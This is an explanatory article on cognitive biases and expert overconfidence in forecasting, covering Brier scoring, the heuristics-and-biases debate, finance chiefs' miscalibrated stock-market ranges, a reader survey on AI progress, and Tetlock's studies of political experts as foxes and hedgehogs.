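# Cognitive biases and expert overconfidence in forecasting technology and catastrophe

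## How forecasts are scored and what counts as a bias

A cognitive bias is an error of judgment that runs in one direction across many judgments. Overconfidence is being more certain than is justified. Psychologists have studied both since at least the 1970s, often by giving students quiz questions and short written puzzles, and other researchers have since used overconfidence to explain wars, strikes, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. Forecasts of new technology and disaster are an obvious place to look for the same errors, because the stakes are high, the outcome may not be known for decades, and the people who know most about a subject often have something to gain from a particular answer. Researchers need some way of scoring a forecast before they can call it biased.

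### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events given an 80% chance should happen 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. Suppose three people forecast rain for the same ten days, and it rains on five of those days.

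| Day | Rain? | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | yes | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | yes | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | yes | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | no | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 6 | yes | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | no | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 8 | no | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | no | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | no | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated because half of her 50% days were wet, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben is calibrated too, since four of his five 80% days and one of his five 20% days were wet, and he can also tell wet days from dry ones. Carla sorts the days as Ben does, but she claims certainty and is wrong twice.

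The bottom row gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not, so one miss at 90% adds as much to the total as 81 hits. A forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which always scores exactly 0.25.

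However, ten forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. Suppose 80% is the right probability for each of Ben's five wet-looking days, and the days' weather is independent. Exactly four of the five will be wet only about 41% of the time. All five will be wet about a third of the time, making him look underconfident, and three or fewer will be wet about a quarter of the time, making him look overconfident.

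It is almost impossible to tell from a single forecast whether an expert is biased. An expert who gives a disaster a 10% chance scores 0.81 if it happens, but events that deserve 10% do happen one time in ten. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, call it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate bias from random scatter in forecasts of one event. Adding forecasters gives only limited help, because a hundred experts who all dismissed the same pandemic have still missed only one event. A single outcome can, however, prove a forecast of 0% or 100% wrong. An experimenter can also show bias without waiting for any outcome, by changing a fact that should matter and checking whether people's answers change.

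### Four ways to be wrong

A bad score can come from bias, noise (random scatter in no consistent direction), missing information, or a motive to misstate one's beliefs. Satopää and colleagues use a coin game to separate bias, noise and information. Someone flips a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing more should say 25%, the base rate (how often the event has happened in comparable past cases). A forecaster who hears the result of the first toss should say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head. These answers vary from round to round, but the variation reflects information rather than noise because it follows the result of the first toss.

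A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and has no other information, says 36% in every round. This forecast is biased because it is consistently too high. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first toss of the game, and says 0% or 50% accordingly. These forecasts still average 25%, so they are unbiased, but they are noisy because they vary in a way unrelated to the outcome. Over many rounds, the Brier scores are 0.125 for the forecaster who saw the first toss, 0.188 for the one who knew nothing, 0.200 for the biased one and 0.250 for the noisy one, so in this game a fairly serious bias reduces accuracy less than noise does.

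The statistical model in the paper generalises the game. An event happens when a hidden quantity Z\*, the sum of all the relevant signals, is above zero, and each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z₀. Bias is the average of Z₀ minus the average of Z\*. Information is the covariance of the two, a measure of how far they move together. Noise is the remaining variation in Z₀, Var(Z₀) − Cov(Z₀, Z\*). Estimating these three quantities takes many events. Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. They found that every method that improved the forecasts, even training meant to remove biases, did so mainly by reducing noise.

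The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of any bias left in their forecasts. This is more likely to hold when they face a "proper" scoring rule, one that rewards honest reporting, such as the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 95% to sound decisive raises the expected score to about 0.27.

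Most people who make public forecasts about technology or disaster face no such rule. A founder raising money may announce a date she would not bet on, and an official who wants the public to stay calm may state a probability he does not believe. In the record, a run of such statements looks the same as a cognitive bias. Motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth, falls between the two, because the forecaster believes the number. We can't distinguish these cases from outcomes alone; we also need evidence of what the forecaster privately thought, or of how people with different interests answered the same question.

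### Three kinds of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" runs several errors together as well. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the research into three. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high, like a student who thinks her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of one's answer. The usual test asks for a range, say for the length of the Nile, that is 90% likely to contain the truth, and in the studies that Moore and Healy review such ranges contain it less than half the time. (Researchers have put the same kind of question to finance chiefs about the stock market.)

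People can make one of these errors without making the others. Moore and Healy had 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University each take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy and some very hard. They paid participants for accurately guessing their own scores and another participant's. On the hard quizzes, participants overestimated their own scores, guessing 1.50 on average when they had got 0.71. On the easy ones, they underestimated their scores, guessing 8.64 on average when they had got 8.86.

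These errors can come from quite reasonable guessing. Someone who is unsure how a quiz went should shade her guess toward the score she expected beforehand. Her best estimate is αm + (1 − α)y, where m is the expected score, y is her gut feeling afterwards, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as gut feelings become less reliable. If she expected 5 and got 1, her guess will tend to fall in between, and so be too high. She knows even less about how other people did, so her guess about their scores stays closer to 5. On a hard quiz she can therefore overestimate her own score and also believe, wrongly, that she did worse than everyone else.

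Overprecision is harder to excuse than the other kinds of overconfidence. Changing how the question is asked makes it larger or smaller, but does not reverse it in the studies that Moore and Healy review, and their theory does not explain when to expect it. It also matters most for forecasting, because a person who predicts the date of an invention can misjudge the date and how sure to be of it, rather than her own score on a quiz.

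### Heuristics, biases and Gigerenzer's objection

Much of the vocabulary of bias comes from the heuristics-and-biases programme of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed that people replace the hard task of assessing a probability with an easier judgment. They compared this to judging distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which usually works well enough but makes things seem too far away in poor visibility. The paper's abstract names three such rules of thumb, or heuristics: representativeness (judging how likely something is by how well it fits a type), availability (judging by the examples or scenarios that come to mind) and adjustment from an anchor (starting from some number at hand).

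One experiment demonstrated a bias without needing an outcome to check. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 professionals, and estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer. One group heard that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other heard the reverse. Whatever the sketch said, the odds on "engineer" should have been (0.7/0.3)² = 5.44 times higher in the first group, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. For a sketch with no useful content, both groups said 50%, although people who saw no sketch correctly said 70% or 30%, depending on the pool.

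In another of their studies, participants read descriptions of a student teacher's practice lesson. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, even though one lesson is weak evidence of later performance.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has disputed this programme for more than thirty years. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) argues that the programme's standards of good reasoning are needlessly narrow and its heuristics so vague that they "explain everything and nothing". *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) adds that researchers tend to see bias where there is only random error, or no error at all.

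In his coin example, most people think the string heads-heads-tails is more likely to turn up than heads-heads-heads. Psychologists have counted this as an error, because any given three flips are equally likely to produce either string. But in four flips, four of the 16 possible sequences contain heads-heads-tails and only three contain heads-heads-heads. Over 20 flips, three heads followed by a tail will appear about 75% of the time, and four heads in a row about 50%. People who have watched a limited number of real coin flips are therefore right about which string they are more likely to see.

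Gigerenzer also argues that the errors depend on how the experimenter presents the problem. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) recounts that participants largely stopped ignoring the base rates when his group let them draw the personality sketches from a real urn, so that they could see the sampling was random. He says overconfidence also disappears when experimenters ask people "How many of the last ten questions do you think you got right?" instead of how sure they are of each answer. But while a question about a total can test overestimation, it doesn't measure how sure people are of the total, so overprecision could remain.

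Gigerenzer's wider complaint is that biases may do people little harm. He and two colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies in which people's preferences ran in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) and found none in which anyone lost money as a result. He grants that this lack of evidence does not show that biases are harmless.

Much of Gigerenzer's critique concerns the standard psychologists use to judge answers. That objection largely doesn't apply to forecasts that have come due, because they are judged against what happened. If things that someone calls 90% likely keep happening 60% of the time, that person is overconfident however the task is described. Gigerenzer's distinction between risk and uncertainty is a stronger objection. Under risk, as in roulette, one can list every outcome with its probability. Under uncertainty, nobody can list the outcomes, and he argues that even subjective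 probabilities are then meaningless. Much of what people want to know about new technology involves this kind of uncertainty. The practical response is to turn a vague worry into a yes-or-no question with a date and see who scores well. Some people do, such as the "superforecasters" of the forecasting tournaments, though mostly on questions that resolve within about a year.

Some well-known findings have also failed when other researchers repeated the work. Gigerenzer, who calls himself a contestant in this dispute, lists several. A famous 1973 study of how people judge the frequency of letters had supported the availability heuristic, but his own group found no systematic bias in what he says is the only attempt to repeat it. Another team could not reproduce the finding that people walk more slowly after sorting words associated with old age, and Kahneman conceded that he had endorsed such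 work uncritically in a bestselling book. An analysis of 212 studies of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, found a small-to-medium benefit, but independent researchers found none after correcting for unpublished null results. The findings that matter most for forecasting seem more reliable. Studies decades apart have found that people give ranges that are too narrow, and Moore and Healy found the familiar difference between hard and easy questions again with new quizzes, although this is weaker evidence than a planned replication in many laboratories.

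### Hype, complacency and doom

Forecasts of technology and catastrophe can err in three directions. Hype is expecting too much, too soon. Complacency is expecting too little change or too little danger. Doom is expecting too much danger. One person can make the errors of hype and doom together, by overestimating both how soon a machine will arrive and how much harm it will do. These labels apply only once the outcome is known, or there is at least a good deal of evidence about it. It is too early to call a forecast of catastrophe by 2040 doom, or to call someone who dismisses it complacent.

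The same bias can push a forecast in either direction. Overconfidence is not the same as optimism, as the reference entry *Overconfidence* points out, and pessimists can be overprecise too. Availability might lead someone who has just read about a reactor fire to expect another, and an engineer who remembers thousands of uneventful shifts to expect none. With representativeness, the direction depends largely on whether a new machine reminds the forecaster of the steam engine or of last decade's fad. So a critic who attributes a forecast to the availability heuristic has not yet given any reason to lower it rather than raise it.

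## Finance chiefs' ranges for the stock market

Chief financial officers help decide how much a company borrows and what it builds, so estimating uncertain numbers is a large part of their job. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University researchers asked 2,000 to 3,000 finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of mid-size and large US companies, to forecast the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Usually 5% to 8% replied. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) analysed more than 13,300 of the executives' one-year forecasts.

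Each executive gave the market return she expected, a low figure she thought the actual return had only a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure she thought it had only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% range. The actual return fell within only 36% of these ranges.

The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, from a loss of 2.7% to a gain of 11.8%. Between 1950 and 2011, the market lost more than 13.4% in the worst tenth of one-year periods and gained more than 28.8% in the best tenth, so a range based on history alone would have been 42.2 points wide. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a wider one. A narrower range would be reasonable if the executives could predict good and bad years, but Ben-David and colleagues found no significant relation between the executives' forecasts and the market's later returns.

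The 13,000 forecasts come from 40 surveys, so they can be checked against only 40 outcomes, and each outcome shares nine months with the next. Together they cover about ten years of stock market history. After allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the 36% figure at 7.8 points, so the figure is still more than five standard errors below 80%. They also cite a study of Japanese chief executives over roughly the same years, in which the executives' 80% ranges did almost exactly as badly.

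The crash of 2008 accounts for some of the misses. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) note in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* that none of the 280 executives who answered in the first quarter of 2008 gave a range that contained the following year's return. But even in the calm period from mid-2003 to late 2006, the ranges contained the return only 59% of the time. Boutros and colleagues also added 24 later surveys, running to 2017. The ranges in those surveys did worse, and contained the return 24% of the time, even though there was no crash like that of 2008 in those years.

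The finance chiefs were far too sure of their forecasts, but as a group they were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about the market. In the first ten years, the market's return fell below the executive's range 30.5% of the time and above it 33.2% of the time. In the 14,800 forecasts that Boutros and colleagues could trace to particular people, the average forecast and the average return were both about 5.0%.

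### The same error in the laboratory

Psychologists had found overprecision in the laboratory long before the Duke survey began. For *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982), people gave 98% ranges for quantities such as the number of eggs produced in a year. Such ranges should miss the true value 2% of the time. The participants' ranges missed far more often, and still missed much too often after they had seen their results and improved. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the research of the time, called the bias "nearly universal", and reported that between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside 98% ranges.

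The difference between hard and easy questions in Moore and Healy's quizzes also appears when people choose between two answers and say how sure they are. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever people's confidence changes less than their accuracy does. For example, someone who is 75% sure on average on every test will look overconfident when she gets 60% right and underconfident when she gets 90% right.

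The finance chiefs were also more overconfident in quarters when traders expected unusually large swings in the market. They lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and the ranges contained the actual return only 23% of the time, compared with 51% in quieter quarters. Even in the quieter quarters, they did not become underconfident the way people do on easy quizzes.

### Why the ranges are too narrow

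One explanation is that executives base their ranges on only a few past years, which doesn't require wishful thinking. Suppose an executive recalls n years and gives the worst and best returns as her range. If years are independent and the market behaves as it did before, next year's return is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1 years. It falls outside her range only if it ranks first or last, which has a probability of 2/(n + 1). That is 20% with nine remembered years, as it should be for an 80% range. It rises to 40% with four years and 67% with two, which is close to the finance chiefs' actual miss rate of 64%.

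Nobody knows whether the finance chiefs each thought of only two years. But a handful of examples usually understates how much things vary, so people who don't correct for this will give ranges that are too narrow, even if the examples they remember are representative. The psychologist Peter Juslin and his colleagues have proposed an explanation of this kind.

It would also make sense of an odd result that Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, describe. People who produce their own 90% ranges make them too narrow, but when other people look at those same ranges and judge how likely they are to contain the truth, they say less than 90%. Judging a range that someone else has supplied is easier to do from a few memories. If four out of five remembered years fall inside it, then 80% is a fair estimate of its chances, and such estimates will be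 right on average. (Another possibility is that people anchor on their best guess.)

Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster suggested instead that people want to be informative as well as right. An executive who tells her board that the market will return between −13% and 29% has told them very little, and people often prefer a narrow answer that is slightly wrong to a wide one that is right. On this view, a narrow range may reflect how people normally answer questions rather than how sure they are.

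This probably explains only part of the problem, because the ranges are related to how the executives run their companies. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who gave overly narrow ranges for the market also did so for the returns on their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt, although the data can't show that overprecision was the cause. Drawing on other surveys of finance chiefs, Graham reports in *Presidential Address* that companies base their decisions on miscalibrated internal forecasts.

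Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain why the executives' ranges were too narrow. In early 2011, Ben-David and colleagues asked them to work out, without a calculator, how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of the executives said between 19 and 21. Those who were further off did not give significantly narrower ranges for the stock market.

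The wording of the question can also affect overprecision. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) modestly reduced it by asking for the two ends of a range separately, which may prompt people to look for reasons why the answer could be low and then reasons why it could be high. Haran and colleagues tried both wordings on 103 Pittsburgh residents, who predicted the city's high temperature a month ahead. Their 90% ranges averaged 23.6°F wide when they gave the whole range at once, and 33.2°F when they separately gave a temperature they were 95% sure the high would exceed and one they were 95% sure it would stay below.

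The extra ten degrees of width did not help, as both wordings produced ranges that contained the actual temperature 73.8% of the time. Eight of the separately worded answers went below 30°F or above 119°F, which raised the average width, but widening a range that already contains the actual temperature does not improve the hit rate.

A third method worked better. Haran and colleagues grouped all possible temperatures into bands (below 40°F, 40–49°F and so on) and had participants divide 100% among the bands. The 90% ranges calculated from these answers contained the truth 88% of the time. In a second experiment, on the temperature in Washington, ranges from this method contained the truth 74% of the time, compared with 29% for ordinary 90% ranges. The large gap between the two cities shows how much these hit rates depend on a few days' weather.

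The Duke survey already asked the finance chiefs for the top and bottom of their ranges separately, so having to give both ends at once can't explain their results. A better format might still have improved their answers.

### Could it be random error?

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu (1994) raised the possibility that random error alone can make people look overconfident. Suppose a woman is 70% sure of 100 answers and 90% sure of another 100, and she is right exactly that often. But she reports her confidence carelessly, and for 20 answers in each group she gives the other group's number.

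Of the 100 answers she labels 90%, 80 belong there and 20 belong at 70%, so she gets 72 + 14 = 86 right and looks overconfident. Of the 100 she labels 70%, she gets 56 + 18 = 74 right and looks underconfident. Over all 200 answers, her average stated confidence is 80% and she gets 80% right. A researcher who looked only at her 90% answers would wrongly conclude that she is overconfident.

This is a problem for studies that sort answers by how confident people said they were, but much less so for the finance chiefs' ranges. Random error can lower the hit rate of a set of ranges by shifting some off centre and making others too narrow. However, it should make about as many too wide. If the right width was around 42 points, random error alone would have led roughly half of the executives to give wider ranges, but only 3.4% did.

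### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Some experts' confidence does match their accuracy. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters were "quite well calibrated" when they gave probabilities, and some data suggested that they also avoided overconfidence when they gave ranges, such as for the next day's high temperature. Gideon Keren (1987) found that expert bridge players, unlike amateurs, were well calibrated when they judged their chances of winning as many tricks as they had promised.

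Weather forecasters and bridge players face the same kind of question repeatedly and quickly get a clear answer. Someone who forecasts rain every day for ten years sees about 3,650 outcomes, while a finance chief who forecasts the market's annual return over the same period sees ten. This difference in feedback seems the most likely explanation for the difference between the groups, though Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether the weather forecasters owed their good ranges to experience, training, special instructions or the kind of quantity they were predicting.

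Boutros and colleagues could check what the finance chiefs learned from feedback because many of them answered the survey repeatedly. After a miss, executives widened their next range by only about 2 points, from an average of 12.3. They added about 3 points after their first miss and nothing by their ninth. If the increases shrank evenly from the first miss to the ninth and all of them lasted, they would total 13.5 points and produce a range about 26 points wide, compared with the 40.6 points implied by the market's record from 1950 to 2018.

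The executives who were most overprecise at the start also learned the least, widening their ranges by 3.2% after a miss, while the best calibrated widened theirs by 23.7%. Boutros and colleagues show that this pattern is broadly consistent with Bayesian learning, in which people update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Someone who starts out strongly convinced that the market varies little needs many surprising years to change her mind.

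### Carlini's questionnaire about AI

To test people's confidence about AI, Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies the security of machine-learning systems, put about 30 questions to readers of his website about the state of AI in 2027 and 2030 (*You should forecast the future of AI*, 2024). Half asked for the probability that something would happen. The other half asked for a 90% range, such as for the share of human participants that the best available AI system would beat in a programming contest.

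Less than three months later, Carlini (2025) reported overprecision in *AI forecasting retrospective*, without having to wait until 2027. At most half of the readers could be right about the programming contest, whatever the result, because their ranges were too narrow and too far apart for any one number to fall inside more than half of them. For example, if half of a group says 60–80% and the other half says 85–95%, at least half of the group must be wrong. Any reader who was unsure could have answered 0–100%, which is certain to contain the truth.

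Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and among those who thought it was a fad. His readers chose to take part, so they may not represent people with opinions about AI, let alone experts. But a freak year can't explain his result, as it could the stock market survey's. Readers whose ranges didn't overlap also gave too little weight to the chance that someone who disagreed with them was right.

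Nobody can calculate a final hit rate until the 2027 deadline passes, but some of the lower ranges already look doubtful. By February 2025, Carlini thought OpenAI's o3 model would probably score above 90% on the programming question. He had also asked how many mathematical theorems AI would solve. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post reviewing its author's own predictions, reports that AI agents have since found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. If results like these count, readers who expected almost no theorems were wrong, though those who expected a great many could still be right.

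## Twenty years of political experts' predictions

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock started asking people who analyse politics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015) reports that 284 experts made forecasts from 1983 to 2003. They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience.

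Unlike the finance chiefs, who all forecast the same stock market, Tetlock's experts forecast elections, wars and growth rates in many countries, so one freak event could not invalidate the whole test. They also answered anonymously, so they had little to gain from sounding more confident than they were.

### What the experts had to beat

A typical question had three possible answers. One asked whether a government would lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. Another asked whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The expert rated the likelihood of each answer from 0 to 10, and the ratings added up to 10, so ratings of 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Most forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead.

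This format probably explains why accounts of the study disagree about its size. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the total at about 28,000 predictions, while other accounts give 82,361. Each question called for three probabilities, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,500. The smaller number better reflects the amount of evidence, because any two of an expert's three probabilities determine the third.

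Tetlock compared the experts with random guessing, simple rules that always predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models. Random guessing, which he pictured as a chimpanzee throwing darts, meant giving each answer a probability of one in three. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the simple rules. The statistical models did best. The experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but specialists did about as well as experts from other fields who answered the same questions, as Steve LeCompte notes in his review of the book.

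An expert can know a good deal and still score worse than a chimp guessing at random. Suppose she gives her favourite of three answers 80% and the other two 10% each, and her favourite is right half the time. The chimp would pick the right answer only a third of the time. But her Brier score (lower is better), averaged over the three probabilities, is 0.02 when she is right and 0.49 when she is wrong, or 0.25 overall. The chimp, which gives all three answers equal probability, always scores 0.22. If she had said 50%, 25% and 25%, she would have scored 0.21, slightly better than the chimp.

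Tetlock's experts were overconfident. He said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that things they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. They also overestimated the probability of change from the status quo, and specialists did this more than people forecasting outside their own field. Some overestimated change for the better and others change for the worse.

The chimp comparison made the book famous, and some readers took it to mean that experts know nothing. Michael Gove, a British politician who supported Brexit, cited the findings as a reason to doubt the experts who disagreed with him. Tetlock called this kind of argument "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. The experts did slightly better than chance, and people who ignore experts don't usually consult a statistical model instead.

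### Foxes and hedgehogs

Experts' accuracy varied with their style of thinking, but political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made little difference. Tetlock distinguished two styles, which he called "hedgehog" and "fox" after the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin had borrowed the names from an ancient Greek poet, who wrote that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain as much as they can with a single idea, such as the power of free markets, and often call things certain or impossible. Foxes draw on several schools of thought and readily say "maybe". Gardner and Tetlock add that hedgehogs explaining a forecast were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", and that foxes often changed direction with "but" or "although".

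Tetlock gave the experts a questionnaire about how they preferred to think and used their answers to place each of them on a scale from "hedgehog" to "fox". The groups overlapped, so a hedgehog is someone towards one end of the scale rather than a distinct type of person.

Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. Caution alone could have improved their calibration, but not their ability to tell what would happen from what would not. Hedgehogs did much worse than chance. Foxes did slightly better than chance and sometimes slightly better than the simple rules, but even the most foxlike experts did much worse than the statistical models.

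Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field. A forecast based on one big idea can be roughly right about next year but badly wrong about the next decade. Knowledge may also make hedgehogs less likely to change their minds, because it gives them more ways to defend their idea. An economist convinced that deficits end in collapse can probably name a dozen precedents, while an outsider might assume that the government will cope. These explanations are plausible, but Tetlock could not assign people to be foxes or hedgehogs, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in accuracy.

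The public probably hears more from hedgehogs than from foxes. LeCompte reports that experts who appeared more in the media were more overconfident. Tetlock gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of a producer choosing between a guest who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and one who explains at length why the status quo will probably last.

When Tetlock had experts imagine in detail several ways that events might unfold, they judged those outcomes more likely than before, and the probabilities they gave to competing outcomes added up to well over 100%. Foxes were more prone to this error than hedgehogs because they were more willing to take each scenario seriously.

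### How experts took being wrong

Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds once they knew what had happened. He compared this with how much they should have changed their minds according to Bayes' rule. Under that rule, the right change in confidence in a theory depends on how likely the result was if the theory is true and how likely it was if the theory is false.

Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory under which two similar regimes each have a 90% chance of surviving the next five years. Under a rival theory, each has a 40% chance. The first regime survives. Her odds on her own theory were 4 to 1, and she should multiply them by 0.9/0.4, which makes them 9 to 1, or 90%. Then the second regime falls. This had a 10% chance under her theory and a 60% chance under the rival theory, so she should multiply her odds by 0.1/0.6, which lowers them to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

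LeCompte reports that when their forecasts were right, foxes moved 60% as far as Bayes' rule prescribed, and hedgehogs moved 80% as far. When their forecasts were wrong, foxes moved 59% as far and hedgehogs only 19%. Applied to the two regimes, those averages give the following levels of confidence:

| | At the start | After the first regime survives | After the second regime falls |
|---|---|---|---|
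| Bayes' rule | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Fox | 80% | 86% | 65% |
| Hedgehog | 80% | 88% | 82% |

Foxes change their minds too slowly, but they are about equally slow whether the evidence should raise or lower their confidence. Hedgehogs end up slightly more confident in their theories than when they began, even after results that should have made them much less confident. In some of Tetlock's exercises, hedgehogs became more confident immediately after a wrong forecast.

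Experts who had been wrong often argued that they hadn't really been wrong. Tetlock catalogued seven of these "belief system defences". An expert might say that the test of the forecast was unfair, that an outside shock had upset the forecast, that the event had nearly happened, or that it would still happen. Others said that nobody can predict politics, that they had been unlucky, or that they had made the right mistake, because it was safer to err in that direction.

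Any of these excuses can be true. A reformer might well have won an election if someone had not shot him. But the experts did not excuse their rivals' near misses, and they attributed their own successes to good judgment rather than luck. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but they caught up with the foxes only when the credit was implausibly generous.

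Technology forecasts are especially easy to defend by saying that the event is still on its way, because a prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate past forecasts of ten or more years had been, and concluded that they were often too imprecise to judge.

### Who saw it coming?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that the outcome was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants read about the war's background, and Fischhoff told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People who were told an ending rated it as more probable than people who were told none, even when Fischhoff asked them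 to answer as if they did not know it.

In another study from the same year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Later, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened.

Tetlock's experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and their rivals' as less accurate. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes. This may be one reason experts learn so little from their failures, since someone who gave a 20% chance to an event that then happened, but remembers saying 60%, sees little to correct.

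Hindsight bias also distorts arguments about who saw a crisis coming. American intelligence analysts had often warned of forces that could cause unrest in Tunisia and Egypt, but those forces had existed for years or even decades, and the analysts did not predict the uprisings of 2011. Gardner and Tetlock point out that many pundits afterwards called the outcome inevitable. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has a better claim than most to have foreseen it. By his own account, he told an investment committee in May 2010 that the regime of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, faced replacement within a year, and Mubarak fell the following February. Hindsight bias cannot explain a dated prediction like this, but to judge how much skill it took, we would also need to know how often he had predicted the fall of regimes that survived.

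Hindsight can also be unfair to forecasters who miss an event. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. Both groups looked foolish after she lost, though candidates with a 70% chance of winning should lose three times in ten. The 70% forecast had a Brier score of 0.49, compared with 0.90 or more for the overconfident forecasts (lower is better).

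Many experts avoid giving numerical probabilities. At a conference covered in a report from Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock complained about phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. An expert who uses such a phrase can claim afterwards to have predicted the event or to have doubted it.

### In defence of hedgehogs

In a reply to Gardner and Tetlock's essay, the economist John Cochrane argued that accurate prediction is a poor test of whether economists understand the economy. If investors could be sure that the stock market would rise tomorrow, they would buy today, pushing the price up until tomorrow's move was unpredictable again. The finance chiefs therefore had a good excuse for failing to predict the market, but not for being so sure of their forecasts.

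Cochrane thinks hedgehogs are better at predicting what a policy will do, such as how much less people will work if a government raises their taxes, because such questions involve so much detail that an analyst needs a few firm principles to avoid getting lost. His example is Milton Friedman, who correctly argued in a 1968 speech that continued inflation would lead to stagflation (high inflation and a weak economy) rather than lower unemployment. Friedman reasoned from one simple theory and ignored the big computer models of the day.

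Gardner and Tetlock were willing to test this idea but doubted it. Governments rarely adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster can always say that nobody tried it. The economist Robin Hanson suggested scoring only the forecasts whose conditions came true, but such a study would need many more forecasts than Tetlock's, which was already very large. Friedman's success is one case, and Cochrane picked it knowing how the 1970s turned out.

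Gardner and Tetlock found another defence more plausible, which is that when something really surprising happens, a hedgehog has usually predicted it. Hedgehogs also predict many surprises that never come, but someone who thinks a missed disaster is much worse than a false alarm might accept the false alarms. LeCompte notes that no reasonable amount of extra credit for bold successes made up for the hedgehogs' failures. And people who fear disaster do not need inflated probabilities to prepare for it. Cochrane himself recommends insuring against events according to how painful they would be as well as how likely they are, so a forecaster can give a disaster a 5% chance and still support spending a lot of money to prevent it.

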